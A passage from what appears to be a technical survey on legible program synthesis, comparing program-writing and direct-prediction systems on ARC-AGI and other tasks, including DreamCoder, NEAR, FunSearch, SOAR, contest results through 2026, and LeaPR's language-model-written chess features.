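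If a model picks the right block with probability p at each step, finding a program of n blocks takes (1/p)ⁿ tries on average. A model that is right half the time needs as many tries as if the language had two blocks, whether it has 60 or 60,000. This is why synthesizers can now work in a general language such as Python, where blind enumeration would find almost nothing.

| Probability of each right choice | Average tries, 6 choices | Average tries, 40 choices |
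|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 1.1 trillion |
| 0.8 | 3.8 | 7,500 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 68 |
| 0.95 | 1.4 | 8 |

A stronger synthesizer reduces the capability lost by requiring legible programs. The language could already express the legible program, but the better model finds it in fewer tries. Moving down this table from 0.8 to 0.9 halves the tries needed for the short program and cuts them about 110-fold for the long one, so the gains are largest on tasks that were previously out of reach.

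Each try takes a language model longer than it takes an enumerator. If the model takes a second to write a program, an enumerator can test a million in the same time. But the model's search would still take only 64 seconds, compared with 13 hours for the enumerator's.

A more serious problem is that real models are not equally good at every step. If five of the six choices have a probability of 1/2 and the sixth has a probability of 1/10,000, the average number of tries rises from 64 to 320,000. A single choice to which the model gives a very low probability can put a short program out of reach. Li and colleagues expect this problem with programs that control robots or model an environment, because such programs are rare in the text that language models learn from. Prompting alone is therefore unlikely to do well, but they think that roughly 100 hand-written examples could be enough to teach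 a model what it needs.

### Hand-built languages

Before such models existed, designers had to make the language easy to search. Sumit Gulwani's language for FlashFill, the spreadsheet feature, is probably the best-known success. Its blocks allow the search to split a problem into parts. To produce "State: Minnesota" from "Conger, Minnesota(MN)", the search can check which parts of the output occur in the input, and find that "Minnesota" does but "State: " does not. It can then look for one program that copies "Minnesota" and another that prints "State: ", and join them.

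When a search can find each part of a program separately, the numbers of candidates for the parts are added instead of multiplied. A program with nine choices and 20 options for each has about half a trillion candidates, but if it splits into three parts with three choices each, the search has only 3 × 20³ = 24,000 to test. This works only if the language's building blocks can be run backwards, from an output to the inputs that could have produced it. There are few ways to cut a short piece of text in two, so a search can try them all. There are endless ways to write 12 as a sum, so programs in a language with arithmetic are much harder to split up. FlashFill is both fast and narrow because its language is built from operations that are easy to run backwards.

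The first successful solvers for ARC-AGI, the coloured-grid puzzles, also searched hand-built languages. Johan Sokrates Wind's solver, which won the original 2020 contest, solved 39% of the public validation puzzles in the comparison by Li and colleagues, about the same as the 38% their own model solved by writing up to 20,000 Python programs per puzzle. However, Wind had looked at the validation puzzles while designing the solver, and it solved only about 20% of the contest's hidden puzzles. A hand-built language can fit the tasks its designer has seen much better than it fits new ones.

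The second version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, is harder for this approach. Its designers removed the puzzles that brute-force search could solve, and most of the new ones combine two or more hidden rules. If a rule takes four choices from 20 blocks, there are 160,000 possible rules and about 26 billion possible sequences of two.

### Libraries learned from solved tasks

A system can also build up its own language as it works. DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2021) starts with a small set of basic blocks and a batch of tasks. It searches for programs that solve the tasks, and at first it solves only the easy ones. It then looks for fragments that recur in its solutions and turns a fragment into a new block if doing so reduces the combined length of the solutions and the library of blocks. Next, it trains a small neural network to predict which blocks a task will need, using both the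 solved tasks and new ones it makes by running random programs. It then goes back to the tasks it couldn't solve.

This process finds blocks that replace several choices on many tasks, which the arithmetic shows are the kind worth adding. It adds a block only if doing so shortens the whole collection, which excludes blocks that would help with one task and slow down the rest.

Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder on 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 program-synthesis competition. Before learning, it solved 3.7% of them within ten minutes each. After practising on other text-editing tasks, it solved 79.6%. The competition's best entry, a solver called CVC4, solved 82.4% with an hour and eight processors per problem. With the same time and processors, DreamCoder solved 84.3%, so its learned library did about as well as expert engineering on these problems.

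DreamCoder was slow to find good blocks. Bowers and colleagues (2023) replaced the search step with Stitch, which was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster and found libraries of similar quality. Learned blocks also have no names, which matters more for legibility because a program built from them can be short and still hard to understand. LILO, by Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), has a language model write a name and a short description for every new block. This made the code easier to read. It also helped the synthesizer solve more tasks, because the synthesizer is a language model too and uses the names.

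Library learning builds new blocks from fragments of earlier solutions, so the first round of search has to solve at least one task. The early tasks also have to resemble the later ones, or the new blocks only widen the search.

### Python with a library, or a small language after all

Li and colleagues argue against restricted languages, at least for tasks as varied as those in ARC-AGI. They say that any such language, however carefully designed, will exclude programs that an open-ended set of tasks might plausibly need. They recommend a domain-specific library instead, which adds functions to a general language without removing any of its features. Their Python library has functions for detecting symmetries and picking out the objects in a grid, which they collected while writing 100 solutions by hand. Calling these functions keeps the solution to a typical puzzle short, and unusual puzzles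 can still be solved with longer programs in ordinary Python.

In Wilson's terms, the library is a soft bias, which favors some programs without ruling out others. The argument for a soft bias is strong when a good proposer is available, because the proposer makes it practical to search a wide language. Without one, adding all of Python would make the search impractical, so designers in 2020 had good reason to keep their languages small.

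Following the recommendation does make programs less legible, though. Someone who has learned the 20 blocks of a DSL can read any program in it and knows what such a program cannot do. A Python program can do almost anything, so the reader has to check more. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the knowledge in their library came from people. They would prefer a system that discovered it through practice, and they mention library learning as one way to do this.

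In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested how far a solver could get on ARC-AGI without a neural network. Their solver, AlexNot (2026), looks for the program that best compresses a puzzle's examples, so it favours programs that are accurate and short. It improves candidate programs by evolutionary search, guided by hand-written pattern-matchers for basic ideas such as movement and counting. A person can read every step of its reasoning.

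AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle at a cost of $0.000035. Chollet and colleagues report that the top entry in the 2025 contest, a neural system called NVARC, scored 24% at about $0.20 per puzzle, and that the third-place entry scored 12.64%. The contest used private puzzles, so this comparison probably overstates AlexNot's relative performance somewhat. Even if processor time cost ten times the roughly 0.4 cents per hour implied by AlexNot's quoted figure, AlexNot would still be more than 500 times cheaper than NVARC.

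AlexNot is fast enough that Case and Danger could run it together with NVARC within the contest's limits, and the combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. NVARC's winning score was 24.03%, which suggests a gain of 7.5 points, but the two scores may come from different sets of puzzles, so the real gain could be smaller. Any real gain means that the symbolic solver finds answers the neural one misses, while adding very little computing time.

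Other systems have since gone far beyond both. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2026 contest, where entries must run offline, scored 91.25%. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. AlexNot is therefore good evidence that a small language can solve some puzzles at very low cost, but not that it can handle the rest.

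AlexNot's failure on 87% of the puzzles is consistent with Li and colleagues' argument but doesn't prove it. AlexNot's language may be unable to express the missing programs, or the programs may be too long to find in 30 seconds. Running the search with a larger budget can help distinguish these explanations, since a score that keeps rising suggests that the search was the limit, while a flat score suggests the language was. Even a thousandfold increase would cost only 3.5 cents per puzzle. Case and Danger describe AlexNot as a proof of concept and do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

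### What a penalty on size does to accuracy

Shah and colleagues measured how much accuracy a program loses when it has to be small. Their method, NEAR, dates from 2020, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. But few experiments separate the effect of the language from that of the search so clearly.

The tasks were to label behaviour in tracking data, for example to say in which frames of a recording one mouse is sniffing another. The language has arithmetic, if-then-else, operations that run along a sequence, and weighted sums of chosen measurements such as position or speed. NEAR looks for the program that minimises

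λ × (size of the program) + (prediction error),

where the size is a sum of costs for the grammar rules used, and λ sets how much the designer cares about it.

To search efficiently, NEAR fills the gaps in a half-written program with small neural networks and trains the combination. The networks can approximate nearly any code that might fill the gaps, so the error of the combination is roughly the lowest that any completion of the program could reach. If that error is higher than the error of a finished program the search has already found, the search can skip all the completions, which may number in the millions.

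On the sniffing task, Shah and colleagues compared programs by F1 score, which is high only if a program finds most of the sniffing and raises few false alarms. Accuracy is misleading for uncommon behaviour, because a program that never reports it can be right most of the time. They got a program of depth 2 that scored 0.22 with λ = 8, and one of depth 8 that scored 0.46 with λ = 1, close to the 0.48 of a recurrent neural network.

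The short program reports a sniff when the intruder mouse is near the right side of the cage and both mice are near the bottom. Anyone reading it can see that it uses only the mice's positions, not their behavior. The deeper program also uses their speed and the distance between them, and Shah and colleagues concede that it is harder to interpret.

The next table gives F1 scores on all four tasks. The NEAR column shows the better of its two search algorithms.

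| Task | Enumeration | NEAR | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice, sniffing | 0.221 | 0.446 | 0.481 |
| Mice, no behaviour of interest | 0.762 | 0.768 | 0.785 |
| Flies, seven actions | 0.863 | 0.892 | 0.964 |
| Basketball, who has the ball | 0.857 | 0.918 | 0.950 |

Enumeration and NEAR used the same language and the same size penalty, so the difference between them comes from the search. For sniffing, NEAR's better search closed 87% of the gap between enumeration and the network. Someone who had tried only enumeration would have wrongly blamed the language for most of that gap. For the fly data, better search closed only 29% of the gap. The rest may come from the language, the size penalty or programs that NEAR also failed to find.

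Shah and colleagues summarise the loss as at most a 10% drop in F1 score, but this can mean many more mistakes. On the fly data, NEAR's best program mislabelled 12.4% of cases and the network 3.7%, a more than threefold difference.

### Language models as building blocks

Every language so far needs someone to decide which measurements its programs can use, and its programs can't use whatever that person leaves out. Wang and colleagues avoid this by making a language model one of the building blocks. Their language consists of the input, a branch, and a call to the model with a written instruction, so its programs are decision trees.

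To learn a tree, a language model is given labelled examples and writes a rule that separates them. The program uses the rule to sort the examples into branches. The model then writes another rule for the branch with the most errors, using the examples there. Each rule only has to deal with part of the problem, and most of the resulting programs reach an answer within three steps.

Wang and colleagues ran one set of tests on pictures of creatures from Palworld, a video game released after the models' training data ended, so the models could not already know the answers. When Google's Gemini both wrote and applied the rules, the programs averaged 84.8% over seven sets of creatures. When the stronger GPT-4V wrote the rules and Gemini still applied them, the average rose to 95.7%. The language was the same in both cases, so the 11-point gain came from the stronger synthesizer. The tree structure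 made a larger difference, since methods that refine a single instruction without branches averaged at most 64.4%.

These results don't measure how much capability is lost by requiring legibility, because the comparison includes no unrestricted network trained on the same pictures. ProtoTree, the closest competing method at 84.3%, also builds interpretable trees, which check whether a picture contains patches that resemble stored ones.

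Whether these programs are legible is also debatable. Wang and colleagues argue that something opaque has to turn pixels into concepts, and that human perception is also opaque, since nobody fully understands how the brain does it. On this view, people need to be able to read only the rule that combines the concepts. To test this, they asked people to classify creatures by following the learned rules. These people averaged 90.4%, compared with 72.7% for people who followed ProtoTree's trees.

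The instructions evidently contain most of what a person needs to do the task, which is a demanding test that few methods for explaining AI systems would pass. The people and the model were similarly accurate, but if they saw the same pictures, they must have disagreed on at least 5% of them and could have disagreed on as many as 14%. The human scores were also noisy, varying by 25 points on one set of creatures.

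Whether people can understand a program depends largely on the questions its modules answer. If a module is asked whether a creature has a horn, a reader can check the answer by looking at the picture. If it is asked whether a loan applicant seems reliable, the reader has nothing to check the answer against, and the instruction reveals little about how the model reached it. A designer could reasonably count a program as legible if people can verify every module's answer on the cases that matter. By that standard, the same language can produce both legible and illegible programs.

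### Evolving a program in small steps

Even with a good proposer, a long program is hard to write correctly in one attempt. If each choice has a 1/2 probability of being right, a 40-choice program takes about a trillion tries on average. Evolutionary search avoids this by rewarding partial progress. Suppose the search can build the program in ten stages of four choices each, and the score improves at every stage. Each stage then takes 2⁴ = 16 tries on average, and the whole program takes 160.

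In FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, people write a program with one function missing and a second program that scores the results. A language model then repeatedly rewrites the better-scoring versions of the function, as in AlphaEvolve.

One of FunSearch's targets was the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions the largest known set had been 496 points, and FunSearch wrote a program that builds one with 512. On a related problem, the researchers read a program it had produced and noticed a symmetry in the solution. They restricted the search to solutions with that symmetry and got a better result. The symmetry would have been much harder to see in a bare list of points, so here legibility improved what the system could do.

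AlphaEvolve, the 2025 successor to FunSearch, can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines, while FunSearch evolved a single function of perhaps 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve also uses much stronger language models and typically needs thousands of samples from them, while FunSearch needed millions. Stronger models would be expected to need fewer samples, but this is not a clean measurement of their effect because the two systems worked on different problems with different methods. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Strassen's 1969 method.

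In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known solution on most of them and improved on it in several cases. Evolutionary search also works on ARC-AGI, where SOAR retrains its language model on the programs the search finds.

Success can still depend on luck. Only about one in 35 FunSearch runs reached the best result, so a 95% chance of reproducing it would require about 100 runs. A fair cost multiplier should include the failed runs.

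The approach also needs a score that rises before the program is finished. The number of points in a set or multiplications saved works, because a slightly better program gets a slightly better score. If a test can only be passed or failed, partial progress doesn't raise the score, and the search again has to get all 40 choices right at once.

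## Inferring a program from a few examples versus predicting the answer directly

A system that doesn't have to be legible can predict the answer directly, without searching for a program. Comparing the two approaches on the same tasks is the most direct way to measure how much capability a system loses when it must infer a program. Most of the measurements come from ARC-AGI, the coloured-grid puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019 to test how well a system learns new skills.

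### The grid puzzles

In each puzzle, the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every worked example into the second, and the solver has two attempts to apply it to a new grid. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. An answer counts as wrong if any cell is wrong.

Suppose every input shows several blue shapes, and every output shows the same shapes with the largest in red. A program for this puzzle would find the connected shapes, count the cells in each and recolour the one with the most. A direct predictor generates the finished grid cell by cell. Every system submits a grid, because that is what the benchmark scores, so the systems differ in whether a program computed it.

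The original version, ARC-AGI-1, has 400 public training puzzles, 400 public validation puzzles, and hidden puzzles for contests. According to figures that Li and colleagues cite, the average person solves about 60% of the validation puzzles and the best person solved 98%.

*ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes three evaluation sets for the harder ARC-AGI-2, each with 120 puzzles. At least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts. Anyone can see the public set, a few outside companies may have seen the semi-private set while running their models on it, and no third party has seen the private set. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) points out that in some of the puzzles, a rule applies only when a cue appears in the grid, or symbols get their meaning from the puzzle itself.

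### One base model, trained two ways

Li and colleagues needed far more puzzles than the benchmark offers, so they had a language model write them. They started with their 100 hand-written solutions, each containing an English description, a Python function that solves the puzzle, and a second program that generates random input grids for it. The language model combined the descriptions into new ones and wrote both programs for each. Running the programs produced complete puzzles, each with a known rule f. The main comparison used 100,000 of these puzzles.

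They then trained two copies of the same Llama model on these puzzles. Both copies received the worked examples and the new input. The inductive copy learned to write the program f by minimising −log i(f | x_train, y_train, x_test), where i is the probability it gives to the correct program. The transductive copy learned to output the answer grid by minimising −log t(y_test | x_train, y_train, x_test), where t is the probability it gives to the correct grid. The copies differed only in their training target. Even the transductive copy learned from grids that readable programs had produced.

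The table shows the share of the 400 validation puzzles that each model solved. The combined system looks for a program first and uses direct prediction only if no program reproduces the worked examples.

| Training puzzles | Programs | Direct prediction | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, descriptions by GPT-4o-mini | 11.07% | 13.50% | 19.50% |
| 100,000, descriptions by GPT-4 | 18.78% | 15.25% | 26.50% |
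| 200,000 | 30.50% | 19.25% | 37.50% |
| 200,000, with test-time training | 30.50% | 29.75% | 43.25% |
| 400,000, with test-time training and reranking | 38.00% | 43.00% | 56.75% |

With better training data, the program writer overtook the direct predictor. When GPT-4 wrote the descriptions instead of the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the program writer gained nearly 8 points and the direct predictor gained less than 2. Writing more starting solutions by hand soon stopped helping, but generating more synthetic puzzles from them continued to help.

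Test-time training helps only the direct predictor in this table. Before answering a puzzle, the system briefly trains the network on that puzzle's worked examples, typically treating each one in turn as a practice question and adding rotated or recoloured copies. Reranking uses the network to score candidate answers on several transformed versions of the puzzle, then picks the answer most likely across all of them. A rotated puzzle should have a rotated answer, so agreement between versions is a rough substitute for checking a program against the worked examples. With the 400,000 puzzles, direct prediction alone solved 29%. Reranking raised that to 35%, test-time training to 39%, and the two together to 43%.

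The final row is therefore less well controlled than the others. It includes extra steps at test time, and the largest data set had 100,000 examples that only the direct predictor could use. In the 200,000-puzzle run without the extra steps, the program writer led by 11 points, although it had 10,000 attempts at each puzzle.

Li and colleagues found that most of the puzzles one method solved were ones the other failed. Their repeated training runs suggest that this wasn't luck, because the program writers tended to solve the same puzzles as each other, and so did the direct predictors, but a program writer's successes were a poor guide to a direct predictor's. The result surprised them, partly because RobustFill, a well-known 2017 study of text editing, had found programs simply better. They attribute the difference between the two results to the wider range of rules in ARC-AGI.

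### Why the search budget matters so much

Li and colleagues also entered the ARC-AGI-1 contest, whose hardware couldn't run their full system. They cut the number of programs per puzzle from 20,000 to a few hundred, dropped test-time training and had the direct predictor consider fewer candidate answers. On the private puzzles, programs alone solved 4%, direct prediction alone 18% and the combination 19%, so using only programs would have lost more than three quarters of the combined system's score.

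On the public puzzles, the same cuts lowered the program writer's score from 38% to 14% and the direct predictor's from 43% to 32.25%. The program writer lost more because it relies on repeated attempts. If each program has probability p of being right, at least one of n programs is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance that one program is right | With 384 programs | With 20,000 programs |
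|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 98% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 32% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4% | 18% |

One right program is usually enough, because the worked examples eliminate nearly all the wrong ones. Generating fewer programs does little harm on puzzles where right programs are common, but it leaves nearly all other puzzles unsolved. A direct predictor loses less when it is limited to fewer guesses, because it puts its best guess near the top of its list.

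Going from 384 programs to 20,000 takes 5.7 doublings and gains 24 points, or about 4.2 points per doubling if the gains are even. At that rate, the program writer would need a bit more than four doublings, or roughly 20 times as many programs, to make up the 18 points by which it trails the small direct predictor. This estimate applies to one model from 2024, and a stronger program writer would need fewer programs.

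### Counting, composition and perception

Li and colleagues used ConceptARC, a set of similar puzzles that each illustrate a single concept, to see which concepts suit each method. Inferring a program worked better for counting, while direct prediction worked better for perceptual judgments, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical.

Code that counts cells will always tell a shape of 47 cells from one of 48, while a network that estimates the sizes may not. But to write code that judges whether a ragged shape is "more horizontal", a programmer has to decide what that means. The code could compare the shape's overall width and height, its longest row and column, or the direction in which most of its cells lie, and these can give different answers. A network can learn a workable mixture of such cues from examples without anyone defining it.

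Programs are also good at combining several ideas, though this advantage doesn't show up much in ConceptARC because each of its puzzles needs only one. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation: a program can carry out the same operation as the process that generated the data, while a trained network usually approximates it. In one experiment, small networks learned to compute x², and their error fell from about 0.40 to 0.05 as the number of training points rose from 5 to 150. The program x * x gives the exact answer for every input, whereas such a network continues in a straight line outside the range of its training data while x² curves away.

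Small errors accumulate when a task has several steps. If a network gets each of five steps right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all five right only 59% of the time. Rocha and colleagues say their theory predicts the division of labour on ARC-AGI. But Li and colleagues had already published that division, so the theory explains a known result and still needs to be tested on a new one.

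The division may also shrink with scale. Li and colleagues note that, in theory, the two methods shouldn't differ this much, because a transformer with unlimited training data could learn to imitate any program's output. They measured the gap in models trained on limited data, and their experiments can't show how quickly it would close with more.

When Li and colleagues divided the validation puzzles into five groups by how many people solved them, the models did better than people on the hardest group but worse on the easiest. Some rules are evidently short in Python but hard for a person to spot. This is encouraging for legibility, because a person who would never have guessed such a rule may still be able to check it once it is written down.

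### What a programs-only rule gives up

In the largest experiment, the program writer scored 5 points below the direct predictor. But a designer who doesn't require legibility can use both, so the fairer comparison is with the combined system, which solved 56.75%. By that comparison, allowing only programs lowers the score by almost 19 points.

That means the combined system solved 227 puzzles and programs alone solved 152. Every correct answer from the combined system comes from one method or the other, so the direct predictor must have solved at least 75 puzzles that the program writer didn't. By the same reasoning, the program writer solved at least 55 that the direct predictor didn't, so banning programs would also have reduced the number solved.

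The combined system gives up legibility on the puzzles where it uses direct prediction, and its score doesn't show how many there are. A designer who needs a rule for every decision can have the system decline to answer when no program fits. This keeps the 19-point loss but makes most failures visible, whereas a direct predictor always produces an answer.

Roughly 9% of the programs that fit the examples are wrong on the new grid, and voting removes part of this error. In about half of the puzzles with any of these wrong programs, most of the fitting programs still gave the right grid, so choosing the most common output would discard the wrong ones. In the other half, the wrong rule was at least as common as the right one, and a reader of the winning program would need to notice that it used the wrong rule.

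Direct prediction can also help a system choose among programs. In Lee and colleagues' work on spreadsheet puzzles, a language model predicts outputs for the new inputs, and the system discards candidate programs whose outputs don't match. The final answer still comes from a program that people can read. This method can improve accuracy only when the synthesizer has written a correct program, which it failed to do for most of the 75 puzzles.

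### Learning from failed programs

Li and colleagues' program writer started from solutions that people had written. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) introduces SOAR, a system that removes the need for these by training a language model on its own attempts at ARC-AGI-1.

For each puzzle, the model writes 3,000 Python programs. It then makes 3,000 repairs, each based on a program and the wrong grids that program produced. The search mostly chooses promising programs to repair but sometimes tries neglected ones. SOAR then runs all 6,000 programs on the new grid and takes a weighted vote, in which programs that get more of the worked examples right count for more. It submits the two grids with the most support as its two attempts. The vote makes SOAR slightly less legible than it sounds, because a winning grid can come from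 many different programs, including some that fail one of the examples.

After the search, SOAR trains the model to write and repair programs better. Most attempts fail, but SOAR can train on those too, because a program that fails one puzzle can correctly solve another. For example, a program that was meant to recolour the largest shape but recolours the smallest is a correct solution to a puzzle that asks for the smallest. SOAR runs the failed program on the original inputs, treats the outputs as correct, and adds the program and the new puzzle to its training data. With 6,000 programs for each of 400 training puzzles, this gives 2.4 million examples, of which SOAR keeps at most 50 per puzzle. Direct prediction has no equivalent step, because a wrong grid doesn't come with a rule that would make it the right answer to a different puzzle.

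The open models Pourcel and colleagues used solved 1–2% of the test puzzles without search and 14–26% with it, depending on model size. Four rounds of training added 10–19 points across the sizes. Practising on the test puzzles without their answers added another 3–5 points. The best result was 52%.

A single attempt by a stronger commercial model was no substitute, as GPT-4.1 solved 8% and Claude 4 Sonnet 20.75%. More search couldn't replace training either, because Pourcel and colleagues found that a model that doesn't learn gains less and less from additional attempts. Search gained one or two points per doubling on average over the roughly twelve and a half doublings from one program to 6,000. Even at the higher rate, gaining another 10 points would take more than 30 times as many programs, and the falling returns would push that figure higher.

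SOAR's 52% is well above the 43% that Li and colleagues' direct predictor solved on the same kind of public puzzles, and within 5 points of their combined system. The systems used different base models and amounts of computation, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But SOAR also writes ordinary Python, so its result still shows that a large part of the 19-point loss came from a weak synthesizer.

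SOAR didn't carry over easily to ARC-AGI-2. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis describes how two people spent three months working to extend it to the harder puzzles and scored 1.67% on the semi-private set. Rules with several interacting parts need longer programs, which small models rarely write correctly.

### New combinations of familiar ideas

A benchmark score doesn't show whether a system worked out a new rule or recognised one from training. To test for the difference, Simon Ouellette's *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* (2025) used grid puzzles whose solutions combine familiar operations in ways that the training puzzles didn't. The best method was a form of program synthesis that runs each program while building it and uses the intermediate grids to choose the next step. It generalised better than test-time fine-tuning. Ouellette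 thinks this is because fine-tuning on a puzzle's examples mainly helps a network use what it has already learned.

Nguyen and Trinh found a similar limit while preparing for the 2026 contest. They took a model that outputs grids and trained it on 36,000 puzzles generated by 72 short programs, along with about 1,000 real ones. Its accuracy on new puzzles from the same 72 programs rose from 5.8% to 61.7%. On a sample of real ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the number of correct grids went from 9 to 8 out of 47. They also built a library of 12,000 distinct rules in a small typed language, but training on puzzles from that library didn't help with the real ones either.

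This fits Ouellette's explanation but is weaker evidence for it, because no program-writing model received the same training. The artificial puzzles also looked different from the real ones. In the 12,000-rule library, the output grid had the same shape as the input in about 10% of cases, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set, and the language could not produce an output larger than its input.

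### Results from 2024 to 2026

The 2024 contest raised the record on ARC-AGI-1 from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024), the foundation that runs it. One of the leading teams, the ARChitects, scored 53.5% with a model that output grids and trained on each puzzle at test time. Berman's system, which wrote Python programs, did about equally well that year, but it used a large commercial model and a far larger budget.

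In 2025 the contest moved to ARC-AGI-2, and direct prediction won again with NVARC, a small model that outputs grids. Entries have to attempt 240 puzzles in twelve hours on four modest graphics processors, so they don't have enough computing power to generate thousands of programs per puzzle with a strong model.

With larger budgets, program-writing systems soon did much better. ARC Prize (2025) reports that a harness built by the startup Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score to 54%. The harness has the model write code for each puzzle, run it and repair it. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that by late December 2025, Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles with a newer model, for under $8 per puzzle. Berman's system with English instructions had meanwhile scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. Its gain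 over the earlier Python system can't be attributed to English, because the language models had also improved much during the year.

Some systems combined the two methods. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a solver that collects candidate answers from several sources, including generated code, and compares the reasoning behind them. In February 2026, the solver had the highest verified score on ARC-AGI-2, 72.9%, at $39 per puzzle.

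The next table shows how quickly the scores rose. The figures for Imbue and Deep Think come from *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026), and the one for GPT-6.2 comes from ARC Prize. The systems used different base models, and some were tested on different sets of puzzles.

| System | How it reaches an answer | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC, 2025 | Predicts the grid | 24.0% | $0.20 |
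| Poetiq, December 2025 | Writes and repairs code | 75% | Under $8 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, mid-2026 | Extended reasoning | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| Imbue's Code Evolution Solver, mid-2026 | Evolves code | 95.1% | $8.71 |
| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | Model tested without a special solver | 95.8% | Not listed |

If Imbue's answers all came from its programs, requiring programs lowered its score by at most 4.9 points on the puzzles it attempted, since no system can score above 100%. Imbue's system was also cheaper than Deep Think, which did not have to produce a program. Several models now score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Top scores on both versions of the benchmark are now so close to 100% that neither can reveal a large loss in accuracy for systems with generous budgets.

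Direct prediction has changed since Li and colleagues' experiment, in which the model produced the grid at once. Current models first reason at length in words. Nguyen and Trinh cite tests of one such model, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8, on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It scored 1.5% with reasoning turned off, 22.8% with low effort and 42.4% with high effort. Direct predictors now also depend on test-time compute, so they have lost some of the advantage they had when compute is limited. Their written reasoning may state the rule in English, but such a rule, like Berman's instructions, can be tested only loosely.

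Programs are still useful to these models as a check. In Nguyen and Trinh's contest entries, the Qwen model first answered with a grid, then wrote a Python program and tested it on the worked examples. A program that passed gave a second answer that was usually right. Within the contest's time limit, this version scored 44.03%, up from 26.81% for the base model. Most of the improvement came from the new procedure, which also made better use of the available time. A larger model with a program-checking tool scored 56.67%, while the best grid-only configuration averaged 33.06%. The three models differ in size and training, so these scores don't isolate what the programs contributed.

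Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the 2026 results, which ARC Prize announced on 4 December. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* had set 85% as the target for the grand prize. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. Faisal does not say whether the winning systems wrote programs, predicted grids or did both.

If Chen's system answers only with programs, then restricting answers to programs lowers the score by at most 8.75 points on contest hardware, where programs did worst in 2024. If it predicts grids, its score is evidence that direct prediction has improved, but it doesn't show how much the restriction lowers scores. If it does both, the loss can be measured by switching off direct prediction and seeing how far the score falls. The contest required winners to publish their code, so other researchers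 can run that test.

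## Learning readable features from large data sets

A grid puzzle comes with about three examples, and the hard part is finding any rule that fits them. Other tasks come with thousands or millions of examples and are hard because a single raw value, such as one pixel or one square of a chessboard, means very little. Neural networks deal with this by learning features, which are useful quantities calculated from the raw values, but people usually can't read these features. Poesia and Sampaio instead had a language model write the features as short Python functions, and they call the result a LeaPR ("learned programmatic representation") model.

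### How LeaPR builds a model

Suppose the task is to estimate White's chance of winning from a chess position. A decision tree checks one feature at a time, and if it has only the raw board, it has to check things like whether there is a knight on f3. After a dozen such checks, it may still have missed a queen on an unchecked square. Material balance is a far more useful feature. It is the total value of White's pieces minus the total value of Black's, using the usual values of 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote this feature in six lines, and a tree can easily beat chance using this number alone.

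LeaPR has two algorithms for collecting features. F2, short for "Features FunSearch", searches for features that help across the whole data set. The language model writes ten functions, and F2 uses them to train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. F2 then scores each feature by how much it improved the trees' splits. It gives the language model the highest-scoring features and a random selection of the rest, and prompts it to write ten more. After 100 rounds there are up to 1,000 features. F2 rescores all the features every round, because scoring each one only once, by what it added at the time, would favor early features that were scored alongside fewer others.

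D-ID3, a variant of the classic tree-learning algorithm ID3, requests features where the current tree errs most. It grows a single tree, and each round has four steps:

1. Find the leaf (an end point of the tree, where it makes a prediction) that accounts for the largest share of the training error.
2. Give the language model the questions that lead to this leaf, and some of the training examples that end up there with their correct values.
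3. Ask for new functions that would separate these examples.
4. Try the new functions, and any written earlier for nodes higher on the same path, and split the leaf with whichever works best.

The features become more specialised as the tree grows, because the examples in each leaf already have a lot in common. Late in one run, GPT-5 mini wrote a 51-line function that adds up how close each side's pawns are to promotion, with extra weight for pawns that no enemy pawn can stop.

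Both algorithms return only a list of features. For the final predictor, Poesia and Sampaio trained a forest of 500 trees on these features, with each tree up to 50 questions deep. A person can read any one feature, but tracing a prediction means following a long chain of questions through each of the 500 trees.

Collecting the features is cheap. A D-ID3 run with GPT-5 mini cost between $0.50 and $5, and an F2 run cost about a tenth as much. Each type of run took 5 to 24 hours on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor.

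Each function comes with a one-line description, which can be wrong. One function in the paper's appendix is described as measuring the pressure from enemy pieces near each king. Its code counts only pieces attacking the king's own square, so it returns zero unless a king is in check. It had the lowest importance of the ten features in its list (0.005), while a count of the squares each side's pieces attack had 0.329. Someone who read only the descriptions would think the model took king safety into account.

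### Chess

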